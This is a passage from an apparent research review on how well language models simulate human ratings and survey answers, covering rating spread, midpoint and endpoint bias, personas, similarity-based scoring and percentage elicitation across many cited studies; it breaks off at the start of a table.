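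Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 hardly changed the model's answers because of how temperature affects probabilities. Moving from temperature 1 to temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 2, each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a rating of 4 a probability of one millionth and a rating of 5 the rest. The square root of a millionth is a thousandth, so at temperature 2 the model would still answer 5 in 99.9% of runs. The chance of seeing even one 4 in 20 runs would be about 2%.

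High temperatures can also ruin a model's text before they add much variety to its ratings. Suppose now the same millionth is shared equally among 100,000 irrelevant tokens. Each has a probability of 10⁻¹¹, whose square root is about 0.000003, but together they would make up 24% of the draws at temperature 2. A reasoning model generates many tokens before its answer, so it would soon produce nonsense.

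Kamath and colleagues found that higher temperatures made the likelihood ratings more varied and brought some models closer to the human distributions, but also sharply reduced the number of usable answers. As the temperature rose, models often began generating endless strings of random tokens before their ratings became as varied as people's.

### Emotion ratings under national personas

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, used six language models to repeat a psychological survey of 598 people from the US, Mexico and Chile. Participants had rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions in four situations, such as doing well in an exam. The researchers gave the models a short persona for each country and asked every question 190 times.

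They measured spread by the effective number of categories, which can be at most 6 on this scale:

| | US | Mexico | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Average of the six models | 2.79 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

The models effectively used about three of the six points, and slightly fewer under the US persona. This may overstate how much their answers varied between runs, because the figures appear to pool each emotion's ratings across the four situations. If so, a model that gave one fixed answer per situation could still appear to use as many as four points. Under the US persona, the models' ratings of positive emotions after a personal failure did not vary at all.

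Two exceptions were Microsoft's small model Phi 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which matched or exceeded the variety of human ratings for friendly feelings under the Mexican and Chilean personas.

The models' ratings varied little within each question, but they exaggerated at least one contrast between emotions. The survey included emotions that connect people to others, such as friendliness and guilt, and emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. Among the connecting emotions, every model rated the positive and negative ones further apart than people did. The moral ratings similarly combined exaggerated differences with little variation.

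Unlike in the moral experiments, the models also got some of the basic comparisons wrong. Americans in the human survey expressed the individual emotions more strongly than the connecting ones, but all six models showed the reverse under the US persona. The models' ratings correlated at .72 with one another on average and at only .47 with people's, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right about people.

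Extra spread did not fix these errors. Most models' answers did not become more varied at higher temperatures, but Qwen's did. Under the US persona, Qwen had used fewer than two effective categories, and it gained 3.4 more. Its probabilities were evidently less lopsided than Llama's were for "only". But Qwen's more varied answers reproduced fewer of the human survey's findings. A researcher who looked only at the SD or the number of categories would have counted this as an improvement.

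### Earlier evidence from answer probabilities

The difficulty with uncertain items appeared at least as early as 2024, when Ross and colleagues tested models on questions such as "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?" People had answered 798 of these questions on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". For each question, the researchers calculated the probability that a model assigned to each of the five answers, rather than running the question many times. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution and the human one.

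The best model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, had an average divergence of .17, half that of a uniform guess (20% for every answer). But the average conceals a large difference between two kinds of adjective:

| | Adjectives like "fake" | Adjectives like "useful" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | .26 | .08 | .17 |
| Uniform guess | .20 | .46 | .34 |

A useful watch is obviously still a watch, so most people gave the same answer and the model matched them well. People were much less certain about fake things, and on those questions the best model did worse than the uniform guess. It answered "Definitely yes" too often and rarely answered "Unsure". Across the questions, its fit also worsened as the human ratings became more spread out.

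Ross and colleagues suggest that people disagree partly because they imagine different things. One person might picture a fake crowd as paid actors, who are still a crowd, while another pictures mannequins, which arguably are not. To imitate this variation, the researchers had Llama write 12 short stories about each phrase and answer the question once for each story. The average divergence rose to .24, so the stories made the overall match with human ratings worse.

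Generated stories did help with some unusual phrases. When asked whether a homemade cat is a cat, people spread their answers over the four options below "Definitely yes", while the model put almost all of its probability on "Definitely yes", for a divergence of 1.00. When the model generated stories about knitted and cardboard cats, the divergence fell to .33. Its single answer had left out interpretations that it could describe when asked. Giving the model different situations to consider can therefore add relevant variation, which a higher temperature does not.

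### Tasks with middling model ratings

Models sometimes give ratings closer to the midpoint of a scale than people do. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), four models rated conditional statements from 0 to 100. Some statements joined unrelated ideas, such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", while in others the first part supported the second. People in an earlier experiment had given the supported statements an average rating of 69. Three of the models averaged between 51 and 56 on them, and the largest Qwen model averaged 66.

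Llama 3.1 70B rated some of the supported statements very high and others very low, for an average of 54. The human ratings clustered more tightly towards the upper end. The model's average was therefore less extreme than the human average, even though its individual ratings were more extreme. Repeated runs on the same statement agreed closely, so most of the spread in the model's ratings came from differences between statements.

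How often models choose the middle of a scale also depends on what they are rating. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models scored texts for sentiment and for political leaning. Between 8% and 27% of the sentiment scores fell in the middle category, depending on the scale, and the models used that category somewhat less than the human labellers did. For political leaning, the models put 44% to 67% of texts in the middle, compared with 19% for the human labels. The comparison is rough because the human political labels were categories rather than scores, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The models were judging texts, not simulating survey answers, but the results still show that models don't favour the ends of the scale in every rating task.

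### Differences between people that repeated runs leave out

Kamath and colleagues gave people and models the same items on the same scale and kept the ratings of each item separate. This makes it possible to distinguish ratings that are in the wrong place on the scale from ratings that vary too little, but 30 runs of a model are still not equivalent to 30 people.

Each participant rated up to 30 items, so a cautious person could give cautious ratings throughout. The researchers deliberately kept such differences by analysing the raw ratings instead of adjusting for how each person used the scale. They argue that someone who never goes above 95 may be choosing never to call an event certain. A model's seventh run on one item has no connection with its seventh run on the next. Even if the runs matched the human spread on every item, they would not include a respondent who was cautious throughout.

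Kamath and colleagues tested whether personas could supply these differences by using a different one for each run on the 30 baseline items. Some personas were demographic, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit close to retirement, and others described a personality. Some models' ratings became slightly more varied, but no model's ratings varied as much as people's.

This is a weak test of personas in general. The researchers made up the descriptions, so no persona described an actual participant whose ratings it could be expected to match. A person's age and job also probably have little to do with whether they think a drought will kill the crops. A persona is much more informative for questions about politics or religion, because people's answers to them differ more predictably with their background.

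## Survey replications, where models often avoid the ends of the scale

When researchers repeat real questionnaires with simulated respondents, the models often give too few answers at the ends of the scale, the opposite of what happened with moral and likelihood ratings. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, provides the most detailed evidence. It compared 37 models with 263 employees in Lithuania who had answered 68 items in spring 2020 about their attitudes to change, job engagement and work performance. Most items used a five-point scale, and 17 used a seven-point scale.

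Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė described 100 of the employees to each model in profiles of 11 facts, such as age, education, managerial role and how relevant recent changes at work had been to them. The model then answered all 68 items in a single reply. The researchers instructed it to use the full range of the scale and not to adjust its answers to look socially desirable. They included this instruction because several models had defaulted to 3 on the five-point scale in pilot runs.

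### Fewer endpoints and more midpoints

The models still avoided the ends:

| | People | Average of the 37 models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers at an endpoint | .27 | .05 |
| Share of answers at the midpoint | .21 | .38 |
| SD of one respondent's answers across items | 1.19 | 0.79 |

All 37 models chose endpoints less often, and midpoints more often, than people did. A version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the human share of endpoints, at about .15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose almost none. The models' answers were also about half a point lower than people's on average.

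The SDs in the table measure how much one respondent's answers vary from item to item. The spread within items was also low, with a median SD ratio across models of 0.55 on the performance items and 0.47 on the engagement items. In the moral experiments, averages close to an endpoint forced part of the variance compression. That can't be the main reason here, because models that favour the midpoint have plenty of room to vary.

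A stronger instruction, which told six models to use the extremes and to answer with the natural variability of a real person, helped a little. The SD across items rose from 0.82 to 0.99, and the share of answers at the endpoints rose from 0.04 to 0.10, still far below the human share of 0.27. Showing the models three real people's complete answers made no difference.

Thirty of the employees rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. Eight answered 1, thirteen answered 2, eight answered 3 and one answered 4, for an average of 2.07. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which simulated each person 20 times, answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs. Its average of 1.99 was close to the employees' average, and 2 was also their most common answer, but the model reproduced almost none of their disagreement.

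Google's Gemini 3 Flash used all five points on the same item, and its average answers for different people varied slightly more than the people's own answers did. But the variation followed a single fact in the profile. The less relevant a person had found the recent changes, the more Gemini's answers expressed dislike of change, with a correlation of −.94. Among all 263 employees, the correlation was only −.14. Gemini's SD on this item looks reasonable, but it gave the high and low answers to the wrong people. For example, one woman who had rated the relevance of the changes 9 out of 10 disliked change more than anyone else in the group, answering 4. Gemini answered 2 for her in 19 of 20 runs and 1 in the other.

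### Prediction and false paths

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained classifiers to distinguish each model's simulated respondents from the real employees. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random simulated respondent a higher score for being simulated than it gives a random employee. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The median AUC was .99, and no model scored below .97. The classifiers had access to all 68 answers, so they could use unusual combinations of answers as well as missing endpoints. Answers drawn from a multivariate normal distribution gave an AUC of .52, but this distribution had an unfair advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the real employees' answers.

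The simulated answers were also poor material for predicting real ones. The researchers used them to fit a regression that predicts a person's work performance from attitudes and engagement, and then tested it on real employees. They measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions / squared errors from always guessing the average).

A regression fitted to other real employees had an R² of .28. Regressions fitted to simulated employees had an average R² of −.14, which is worse than guessing the average for everybody. A few very bad models lowered the average, but the median was also negative, at −.06. Four of the 37 models matched the human result. In GPT-5.4-mini's answers, attitudes and performance correlated at .75, compared with .37 among people, and the regression fitted to those answers had an R² of −1.79.

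Another test concerned mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. In the human data, positive attitudes to change went with higher engagement, which went with better performance. The indirect effect is the product of the two standardized regression coefficients, here .42 × .39 = .16. The median model's indirect effect was .42, so most models got the direction right but greatly overstated the size.

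The models also produced indirect effects that people did not show. The researchers chose seven paths for which the human effect was below .10 and not statistically significant. When they pooled all the simulated respondents, four of the seven effects were significant and above .10. For example, the path from beliefs about change through feelings about change to task performance had an effect of .05 among people and .23 among simulated respondents. The pooled sample was 14 times as large as the human one, which makes significance easier to reach, and the researchers didn't test whether the human and simulated effects differed significantly. With about 100 simulated respondents each, individual models produced a median of two false paths.

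Answers that all depend on the same few facts in a profile will correlate too strongly, which probably causes many of the false paths. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the October 2026 follow-up by the same two researchers, the average correlation between items was .36 for the median model and .22 for people.

### The follow-up with newer models

The follow-up used the same questionnaire and profiles with 47 text-generating models, 11 of them new. People gave 27% of their answers at an endpoint, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and about 3% for the median model. The median SD ratio within items was 0.54. The researchers also corrected their original analysis, which had not reversed the models' answers to negatively worded items. The correction changed the ranking of the models but not the endpoint shares, because reversing a 5 gives a 1, which is also an endpoint.

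The follow-up's figures also allow a rough estimate of spread between items. About 81% of the variance in people's answers lay within items, compared with 40% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.4-mini. Combined with the two models' SD ratios within items (0.39 and 0.28), these percentages imply that the variance between item averages was about 0.9 times the human figure for GPT-6 Luna and 1.3 times for GPT-5.4-mini. The models' average ratings differed between items about as much as people's did, but their answers to the same item showed little of the variation found between people.

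Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each model a combined score that covers item distributions, correlations between items and three other properties. They scored a second sample of 100 real employees in the same way, using the 100 employees in the profiles as the reference. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between item distributions and the reference was about .01 for the second human sample and at least .10 for every model. The best model still had a higher combined score than the second human sample (.84 against .79), which on its own would suggest that a model can replace people. Other components offset the models' worse item distributions, and some of these components vary a lot even between two real samples of this size.

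The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on the scale instead of text. The researchers normally turned these probabilities into one answer by calculating the expected rating and rounding it. With this method, all 14 models chose endpoints less often than people did. But when the researchers averaged the probabilities over the 100 profiles without rounding, the divergence from the human item distributions fell from .22–.41 to .04–.16.

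Rounding the expected rating removes endpoint answers that the model predicted. Suppose a model gives the five ratings probabilities of .10, .15, .20, .30 and .25, the same as the human shares in the first worked example. The expected rating is 3.45, which rounds to 3, even though the endpoints have a combined probability of .35. If every profile produced this forecast, all the simulated respondents would choose the midpoint.

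### Four other datasets

Ahn and colleagues also found low spread in three of their four datasets, with median SD ratios of 0.49 to 0.63. They tested whether the models' distributions had the right shape apart from being too narrow. For 133 items from 18 studies in one of the datasets, they calculated the skewness of each item's answers, which shows whether the answers trail off towards one end. The models' skewness correlated with the human skewness at .40. When the researchers gave the human answers the same averages and spread as the models' answers, the correlation with the original human skewness was still .75. The models' answers were therefore the wrong shape as well as too narrow.

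Ahn and colleagues then compared each model with a rule that predicted, for each participant, the average of the other participants' answers. The rule's predictions have no spread, yet they were closer to individual answers than the models' predictions in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The rule isn't a practical alternative to simulation because it needs human answers to the same question, but the comparison shows that a model can be fairly accurate without capturing much of how people differ.

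Richer personas only slightly improved the models' predictions of differences between people. On the 133 items, predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variance in people's departures from the item averages when the persona was empty, 2.2% when it contained demographic facts and 4.4% when it contained a full record of earlier answers. Most stable differences between people concerned particular questions rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. In a dataset with repeated answers, the model recovered a useful part of these differences on ten policy questions but almost none on 29 others. A persona probably helps most when it contains something closely related to the question.

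### Narrow answers with wide gaps between groups

Simulated answers can vary too little overall and still exaggerate some differences. In an early example from 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer survey questions as different kinds of people. The simulated samples matched human averages but varied too little, and regressions on the simulated answers gave different results from regressions on the human ones. According to Wang and colleagues, the simulated answers also exaggerated partisan and racial affective polarization about sevenfold. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own group than towards the other. On a scale with fixed ends, a gap can be exaggerated sevenfold only if it covers at most a seventh of the scale, so the factor can't be as large for groups that are far apart.

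The two findings are compatible because a model can exaggerate the variance between groups and still produce too little total variance if simulated people in the same group hardly differ.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this for 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They built a persona from each participant's attributes, including country and personal values, and compared the simulated answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own. The table gives variances as multiples of the total human variance. The models' unexplained variances, totals and SD ratios are approximate because they are derived from the paper's averages over the 15 questions.

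| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona explains | .19 | .62 | .47 |
| Variance that the persona does not explain | .81 | .27 | .17 |
| Total variance | 1 | .89 | .64 |
| SD ratio | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Measured in standard deviations, the differences explained by persona were about 1.8 times as large as in the human data for Gemini and 1.6 times for GPT-5-mini. The remaining variance was only a third of the human amount for Gemini and a fifth for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's SD ratio of 0.94 would pass many checks, but it combines exaggerated differences between personas with the loss of most differences between people who share a profile. Running the same prompt repeatedly added variation equal to only 12% of the missing human variation.

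The simulated answers also followed fewer independent patterns. The researchers measured this with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₅²),

where the λs are the variances along the 15 independent directions that principal component analysis finds in the answers. The ratio is 15 if all directions vary equally and 1 if every answer follows a single pattern. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variance in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. When the researchers removed the most influential attribute from the personas, the second most influential one took over for 13 of the 15 questions.

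Suchecki and Florès argue that a model gives the answer expected from a typical person with the profile. Each model's answers correlated below .3 with those of the matched individuals, but above .5 with the researchers' estimates of the average answer for each profile. This would help to explain the missing endpoints, since averages rarely reach the ends of a scale. A perfect forecast of the average for each profile would have an SD ratio of only 0.44, the square root of .19. The models' total spread was much larger because they exaggerated the differences between the averages.

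Models understate the differences between individuals more consistently than they exaggerate the gaps between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact at a time in their profiles to see how the simulated answers changed. Switching a profile between a managerial and a non-managerial role shifted the answers by 0.49 human SDs on average, almost the same as the real difference of 0.46. Changing the level of education shifted them by 0.33, less than the observed difference of 0.44, although only 15 real participants had secondary education. Models can therefore get the gap between two groups about right and still make the members of each group too similar.

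Giving models more information about each person doesn't necessarily restore the missing variation. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews with 19 staff members of after-school programmes. The interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes and covered physical activity, health and work. The models then predicted the ratings, from 1 to 6, that each person had given to 15 items about their reasons for exercising.

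The models' answers varied less than the human answers. Adding the interviews made GPT-4.1's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers more varied and was more useful than adding demographic facts. Errors were larger on negatively worded items, such as those about guilt, which suggests that the models' fit also depended on wording. With only 19 people, the results for individual items are uncertain.

### Possible explanations for the clash

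The studies with opposite results differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the models rated | Facts about the respondent | Ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | How ethical someone's act was | None | Nearer the ends |
| Kamath and colleagues | How likely an everyday event was | None in the main test | Rarely in the middle |
| *Change the Number, Change the Answer* | The political leaning of a text | None | More often in the middle |
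| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | A simulated person's own attitudes and work | 11 | More midpoints, fewer endpoints |

Models may give extreme ratings when they judge an act or event and moderate ones when they describe a person. The moral, likelihood and employee studies fit this, as do product surveys, in which direct ratings of the simulated person's purchase interest cluster at 3. The ratings of political texts do not fit, because the models were judging the texts and still favoured the middle of the scale. None of these studies gave the same models both kinds of task on the same scale, so the idea is plausible but untested.

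How much people agree with each other is a less convincing explanation. Almost everyone agrees that helping a neighbour is good, while employees disagree about whether they like change. But if disagreement pushed model ratings towards the middle, models should have given middling ratings to the likelihood items that divided people. Kamath and colleagues found that the models tended to rate those items well to one side.

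Whether a model gives the most common answer or one close to the average may matter more. When people rate a plainly good or bad act, the most common answer can be an endpoint. For "I don't like changes" it was 2, so a model that always gave the most common answer would never use an endpoint on that item. But this doesn't by itself explain why the models in the employee survey chose the midpoint almost twice as often as people did. Answers close to the average explain the extra midpoints better, and the European Social Survey results support that explanation. Nobody has yet shown, though, that models switch between the two kinds of answer from task to task. Items whose most common answer is an endpoint but whose average is near the middle would make a good test.

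Persona prompts probably contribute to models avoiding the ends of the scale, though the evidence is thin. Models had a persona in the survey replications but not in most of the moral and likelihood tests. In the Lithuanian pilot runs, the models' habit of answering 3 reduced the spread only when they had a profile. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later ran the whole questionnaire without profiles, but they report endpoint shares only for the full profiles. Personas do not always make answers moderate, since the European Social Survey results show that they can also move answers far apart.

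The wording of the scale affects where the answers fall. When the researchers translated the Lithuanian questionnaire into English and kept the same profiles, the models' item averages changed by 0.26 points on average, about five times as much as they did between repeated runs. But this doesn't show that wording can turn a preference for endpoints into a preference for midpoints. Models' answers can also vary less than people's when the scale has no midpoint. This happened in both the exercise questionnaire and the emotion survey described earlier, which used six-point scales, though the emotion survey had a few exceptions.

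The data count most clearly against model generation as the reason models avoid different parts of the scale in different studies. The likelihood study and the Lithuanian survey both included recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the models avoided the middle of the scale in the likelihood study and the ends in the Lithuanian survey. The 11 newest models in the Lithuanian survey had a median SD ratio of 0.46 and an endpoint share of .02, compared with 0.56 and .04 for the older models. Only the difference in SD ratio was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons, and neither difference was significant afterwards. If newer models differ at all, their ratings are even less spread out, which would not explain why other tasks produce extreme ratings.

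Across these studies, models show low spread more consistently than they favor the middle or the ends of the scale. Suchecki and Florès cite a similar result from Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who found that models' answers to opinion polls varied little within a topic, while the direction of their errors changed unpredictably from topic to topic. One exception is the American election survey that Ahn and colleagues used, where the median SD ratio was 0.99. Those answers came from GPT-3, which predates the human-feedback training that later chat models receive. Such training can make a model's output less diverse, but four attitude items and one old model are weak evidence that it caused the difference.

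## What changes the shape of model ratings

Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to see what moves model ratings towards the middle or the ends of a scale. Researchers have varied the form of the question, the numbers on the scale, the information about each person and the model's training.

### Written answers scored by similarity

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, in which 9,300 people in the US rated how likely they were to buy a product, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received an image of each product idea and the demographics of the person to simulate. When asked for a number, the models usually answered 3. They sometimes answered 2 or 4 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas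 most people had answered 4 or 5.

Maier and colleagues blame the request for a number, not the models. Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, gets a rating from a written answer in five steps:

1. The model writes a short statement about whether the simulated shopper would buy the product.
2. An embedding model converts the statement into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
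3. The embedding model does the same for five reference statements, which the researchers wrote in advance to represent the ratings from 1 to 5.
4. Software calculates the cosine similarity between the shopper's statement and each reference statement. For vectors r and a, this is (r · a) / (‖r‖ ‖a‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
5. The software turns the five similarities into shares that add up to 1, giving larger shares to the ratings whose reference statements are more similar.

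The researchers repeated the scoring with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results, so each simulated shopper contributes a distribution instead of one rating. They also tried a simpler method, in which a new instance of the same model read the written answer and converted it to a number. That method avoided narrow distributions only when the prompt included examples of statements and their ratings.

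The distributions were compared using Kolmogorov–Smirnov similarity, which is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative shares at any point on the scale. This measure can make two distributions look more alike than they are. In the first worked example, the largest gap between the human sample and Model A is .25, so their similarity is .75, even though Model A never uses three of the five ratings.

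The researchers also tested whether the simulation ranked the products correctly. They correlated the simulated and human averages, then divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

| Method | Distribution match, GPT-4o | Distribution match, Gemini | Ranking score, GPT-4o | Ranking score, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | .26 | .39 | about 80% | about 80% |
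| Written answer, rated by the same model | .72 | .59 | 85% | 90% |
| Written answer, scored by similarity | .88 | .80 | 90% | about 90% |

Direct ratings ranked the products fairly well despite the poor distributions, because the occasional 2s and 4s went to roughly the right products. A model can also match the distributions well but rank the products poorly. When the researchers left out the demographics, the match between Gemini's similarity scores and the human distributions improved further, to .91, but the ranking score fell to 50%. The human averages were all close to 4.0, with an SD across products of only 0.1, so a model that rates every product positively can match most of the distributions without distinguishing between the products.

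Because the products' average ratings differ so little, much of the human ranking may be noise. The surveys had 163 participants on average, so if individual ratings have an SD of about 1, the averages would vary between surveys by about 0.08 by chance. Dividing by the correlation between halves of the human sample allows for this noise, but it also means that scores can exceed 100%. If the two halves correlate at .50, a perfect forecast of the products' true averages would correlate at .71 with either half and score 141%. A score of 90% means that the simulation ranked the products almost as well as another human sample the size of one half would.

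That is still a good result for a method with no training on the surveys. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on half of the surveys and tested on the others, scored 65% on ranking and .80 on the distributions. But the simulated averages differed too much between products, because the models rated unattractive products lower than people did. Changing the question format fixed much of the error within each product's ratings, but the differences between products remained exaggerated.

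### Where the extra spread comes from

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) compares letting one model write an answer and then rate it to asking a student to grade their own exam. Similarity scoring avoids this because a separate embedding model does the rating. But in a test with 69 written answers, it gave the expected rating for 65% to 67% of them, compared with 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 83% for GPT-4o.

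The results also depended on the reference statements. Everyday first-person statements gave the expected rating more often than formal survey language did, by 29 percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 90% across eight subject areas. Vera Pichardo points out that a good match between distributions can hide such errors, because ratings that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

In a larger test with 345 answers, the error variance was 0.87 with similarity scoring and 0.21 when Claude rated the answers. Vera Pichardo calls the smaller figure compression, but a more accurate rater would also have a smaller error variance. The variance was almost the same when GPT-4o rated Claude's answers, so self-grading was not the cause.

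The larger figure is a problem for similarity scoring because scoring errors can widen a distribution. If every simulated shopper meant a rating of 4 and the scoring was sometimes a point or two off, the ratings would vary even though the shoppers agreed.

The conversion from similarities to shares can also create spread. In one of Vera Pichardo's examples, the similarities between an answer and the five reference statements ranged only from .812 to .895. Shares proportional to these numbers would all be about 20%. To separate the ratings, Vera Pichardo stretches the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and then calculates

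pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is the stretched similarity for rating i and τ is a setting that the researcher chooses. Suppose the stretched similarities are 0, .3, 1, .3 and 0. With τ at 0.2, the rating of 3 gets 93% of the probability and the SD is 0.33. With τ at 1, it gets 37% and the SD is 1.20. The written answer is the same in both cases.

Maier and colleagues' method also gives each statement a distribution, though not necessarily with this formula, so a hundred identical statements would still produce a spread of ratings. Their results show that written answers contain more usable information than direct ratings, but the realistic spread is weak evidence that simulated shoppers disagree with each other as much as real ones do.

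### Percentages instead of single answers

Asking for percentages avoids the scoring problem because the model outputs the distribution directly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared percentages with single answers on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they gave each of four models the demographic profiles of about 100 people. They used one prompt to ask for the person's answer and another to ask for the probability that the person would choose each option. They pooled the results and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution.

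| Model | General Social Survey, single answers | General Social Survey, percentages | World Values Survey, single answers | World Values Survey, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .090 | .011 | .382 | .046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .082 | .017 | .274 | .037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .056 | .023 | .232 | .130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .072 | .016 | .293 | .046 |

Percentages were closer to the human distribution in every comparison. On a question with three options, two human samples of about 65 people each would have an average divergence of .011, so the best result is very close to the human distribution. The smallest model's figures for percentages are unreliable because it failed to return usable percentages in 57% of cases on the General Social Survey and 85% on the World Values Survey. Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed in 40% of cases on the World Values Survey.

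With single answers, the smallest model's distribution was the closest to the human one on the General Social Survey, but its answers matched the fewest individuals (50%, compared with 56% to 59% for the other models). Its errors may have brought its distribution closer to the human one by spreading its answers more widely.

Good percentages do not require good forecasts for individuals. The simulated share of people who say yes is the average of the individual forecasts:

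share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Very different forecasts can have the same average. If half of a sample would say yes, a model gets the share right whether it gives everyone a .5 probability of saying yes or gives .9 to everyone who would say no and .1 to everyone who would say yes.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared the individual forecasts with a lookup table built from other real respondents, which gave the most common human answer for each demographic profile. They counted the option with the highest stated probability as a model's answer. On the General Social Survey, the table and the best model were each right for 58.9% of people. On the World Values Survey, the table was right for about 39% and the best model for 28%. The models' forecasts also gave less probability to people's actual answers than the table's forecasts did, so the scoring method does not explain why the models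 failed to beat the table.

A researcher who needs individual answers could draw one at random from each forecast. This preserves the forecast's spread of answers but makes the individual predictions less accurate. If a forecast of 60% yes and 40% no is correct for a group, always predicting "yes" is right for 60% of its members, while random draws with these probabilities are right for only .6² + .4² = 52%. Separate draws for different questions also would not form a coherent set of opinions.

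Percentages did not remove the exaggerated differences between groups either. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in answers each demographic fact explained, then subtracted the human figure from the model's. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the General Social Survey, the median difference was .10 with percentages and .08 with single answers. In one case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variance in the models' answers. These errors can cancel out in the population total if the model overestimates confidence in one group and underestimates it in another.

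Both surveys are public, so the models may have seen published results during training. That would help them state the percentages for a whole population much more than it would help them predict a particular respondent's answers.

### The numbers on the scale

The shape of the ratings also depends on the scale and the material. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* used the same five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to score texts for sentiment, political leaning and toxicity. The researchers created 16 scales by varying the number of points, whether the scale included negative numbers, and whether the models could use decimals. They compared scales that differed in only one of these ways.

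When the models rated the sentiment of film reviews, they put 39% to 48% of the reviews in the lowest third of the scale and 32% to 44% in the highest third, whereas their political scores clustered in the middle.

The material and the instructions probably explain much of this difference. Film reviews usually take a side, while a sentence from a news article may not express any political view. The models also had instructions to choose the midpoint if the evidence was unclear, and not to infer a political leaning from the topic alone. The human political labels were much less concentrated in the middle, but they classify the news outlet, not the sentence, so they are poor evidence that the models used the middle too often.

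Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of it. Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to these changes. When the models could use decimals, they put 12% to 22% of comments in the top third of scales that had no negative numbers, but 47% to 52% in the top third of scales centred on zero.

This is probably because models treated zero as the absence of toxicity on both kinds of scale. Suppose a comment lies 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gets a 4, which is in the middle third. On a scale from −5 to +5, a model that treats 0 as harmless gives it a 2, which is 70% of the way up the scale, in the top third.

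The numbers that label a scale affect people's ratings too. In a 1991 experiment, respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. A shift in a model's ratings is therefore a fault in the simulation only if people's ratings would not shift in the same way, so a fair comparison needs human ratings on exactly the same scale.

The type of text accounted for 59% of the variation in how often scores changed category, while the choice of model accounted for only 1.3%. More detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference, and more reasoning helped only slightly.

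The order of the options can also matter. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, reversing the options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' single answers on the General Social Survey, while rerunning the same prompt changed only 1% to 3%. A stable opinion should not depend on the order of the options, although the order can affect real respondents too.

### More information about each person

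In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues tested how much a richer persona helps. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each on their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, five games with real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

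The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate every participant with different amounts of information. To test predictions of survey answers, they removed the target questions from the persona. They also removed survey questions from the test that overlapped too much with the interview.

The table compares simulations based on demographics with those based on both interviews and surveys. It also includes Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. The percentages in brackets show how much of the gap between the demographic simulation and people each method closed.

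| Measure | Demographics only | Interviews and surveys | Fine-tuned Qwen | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
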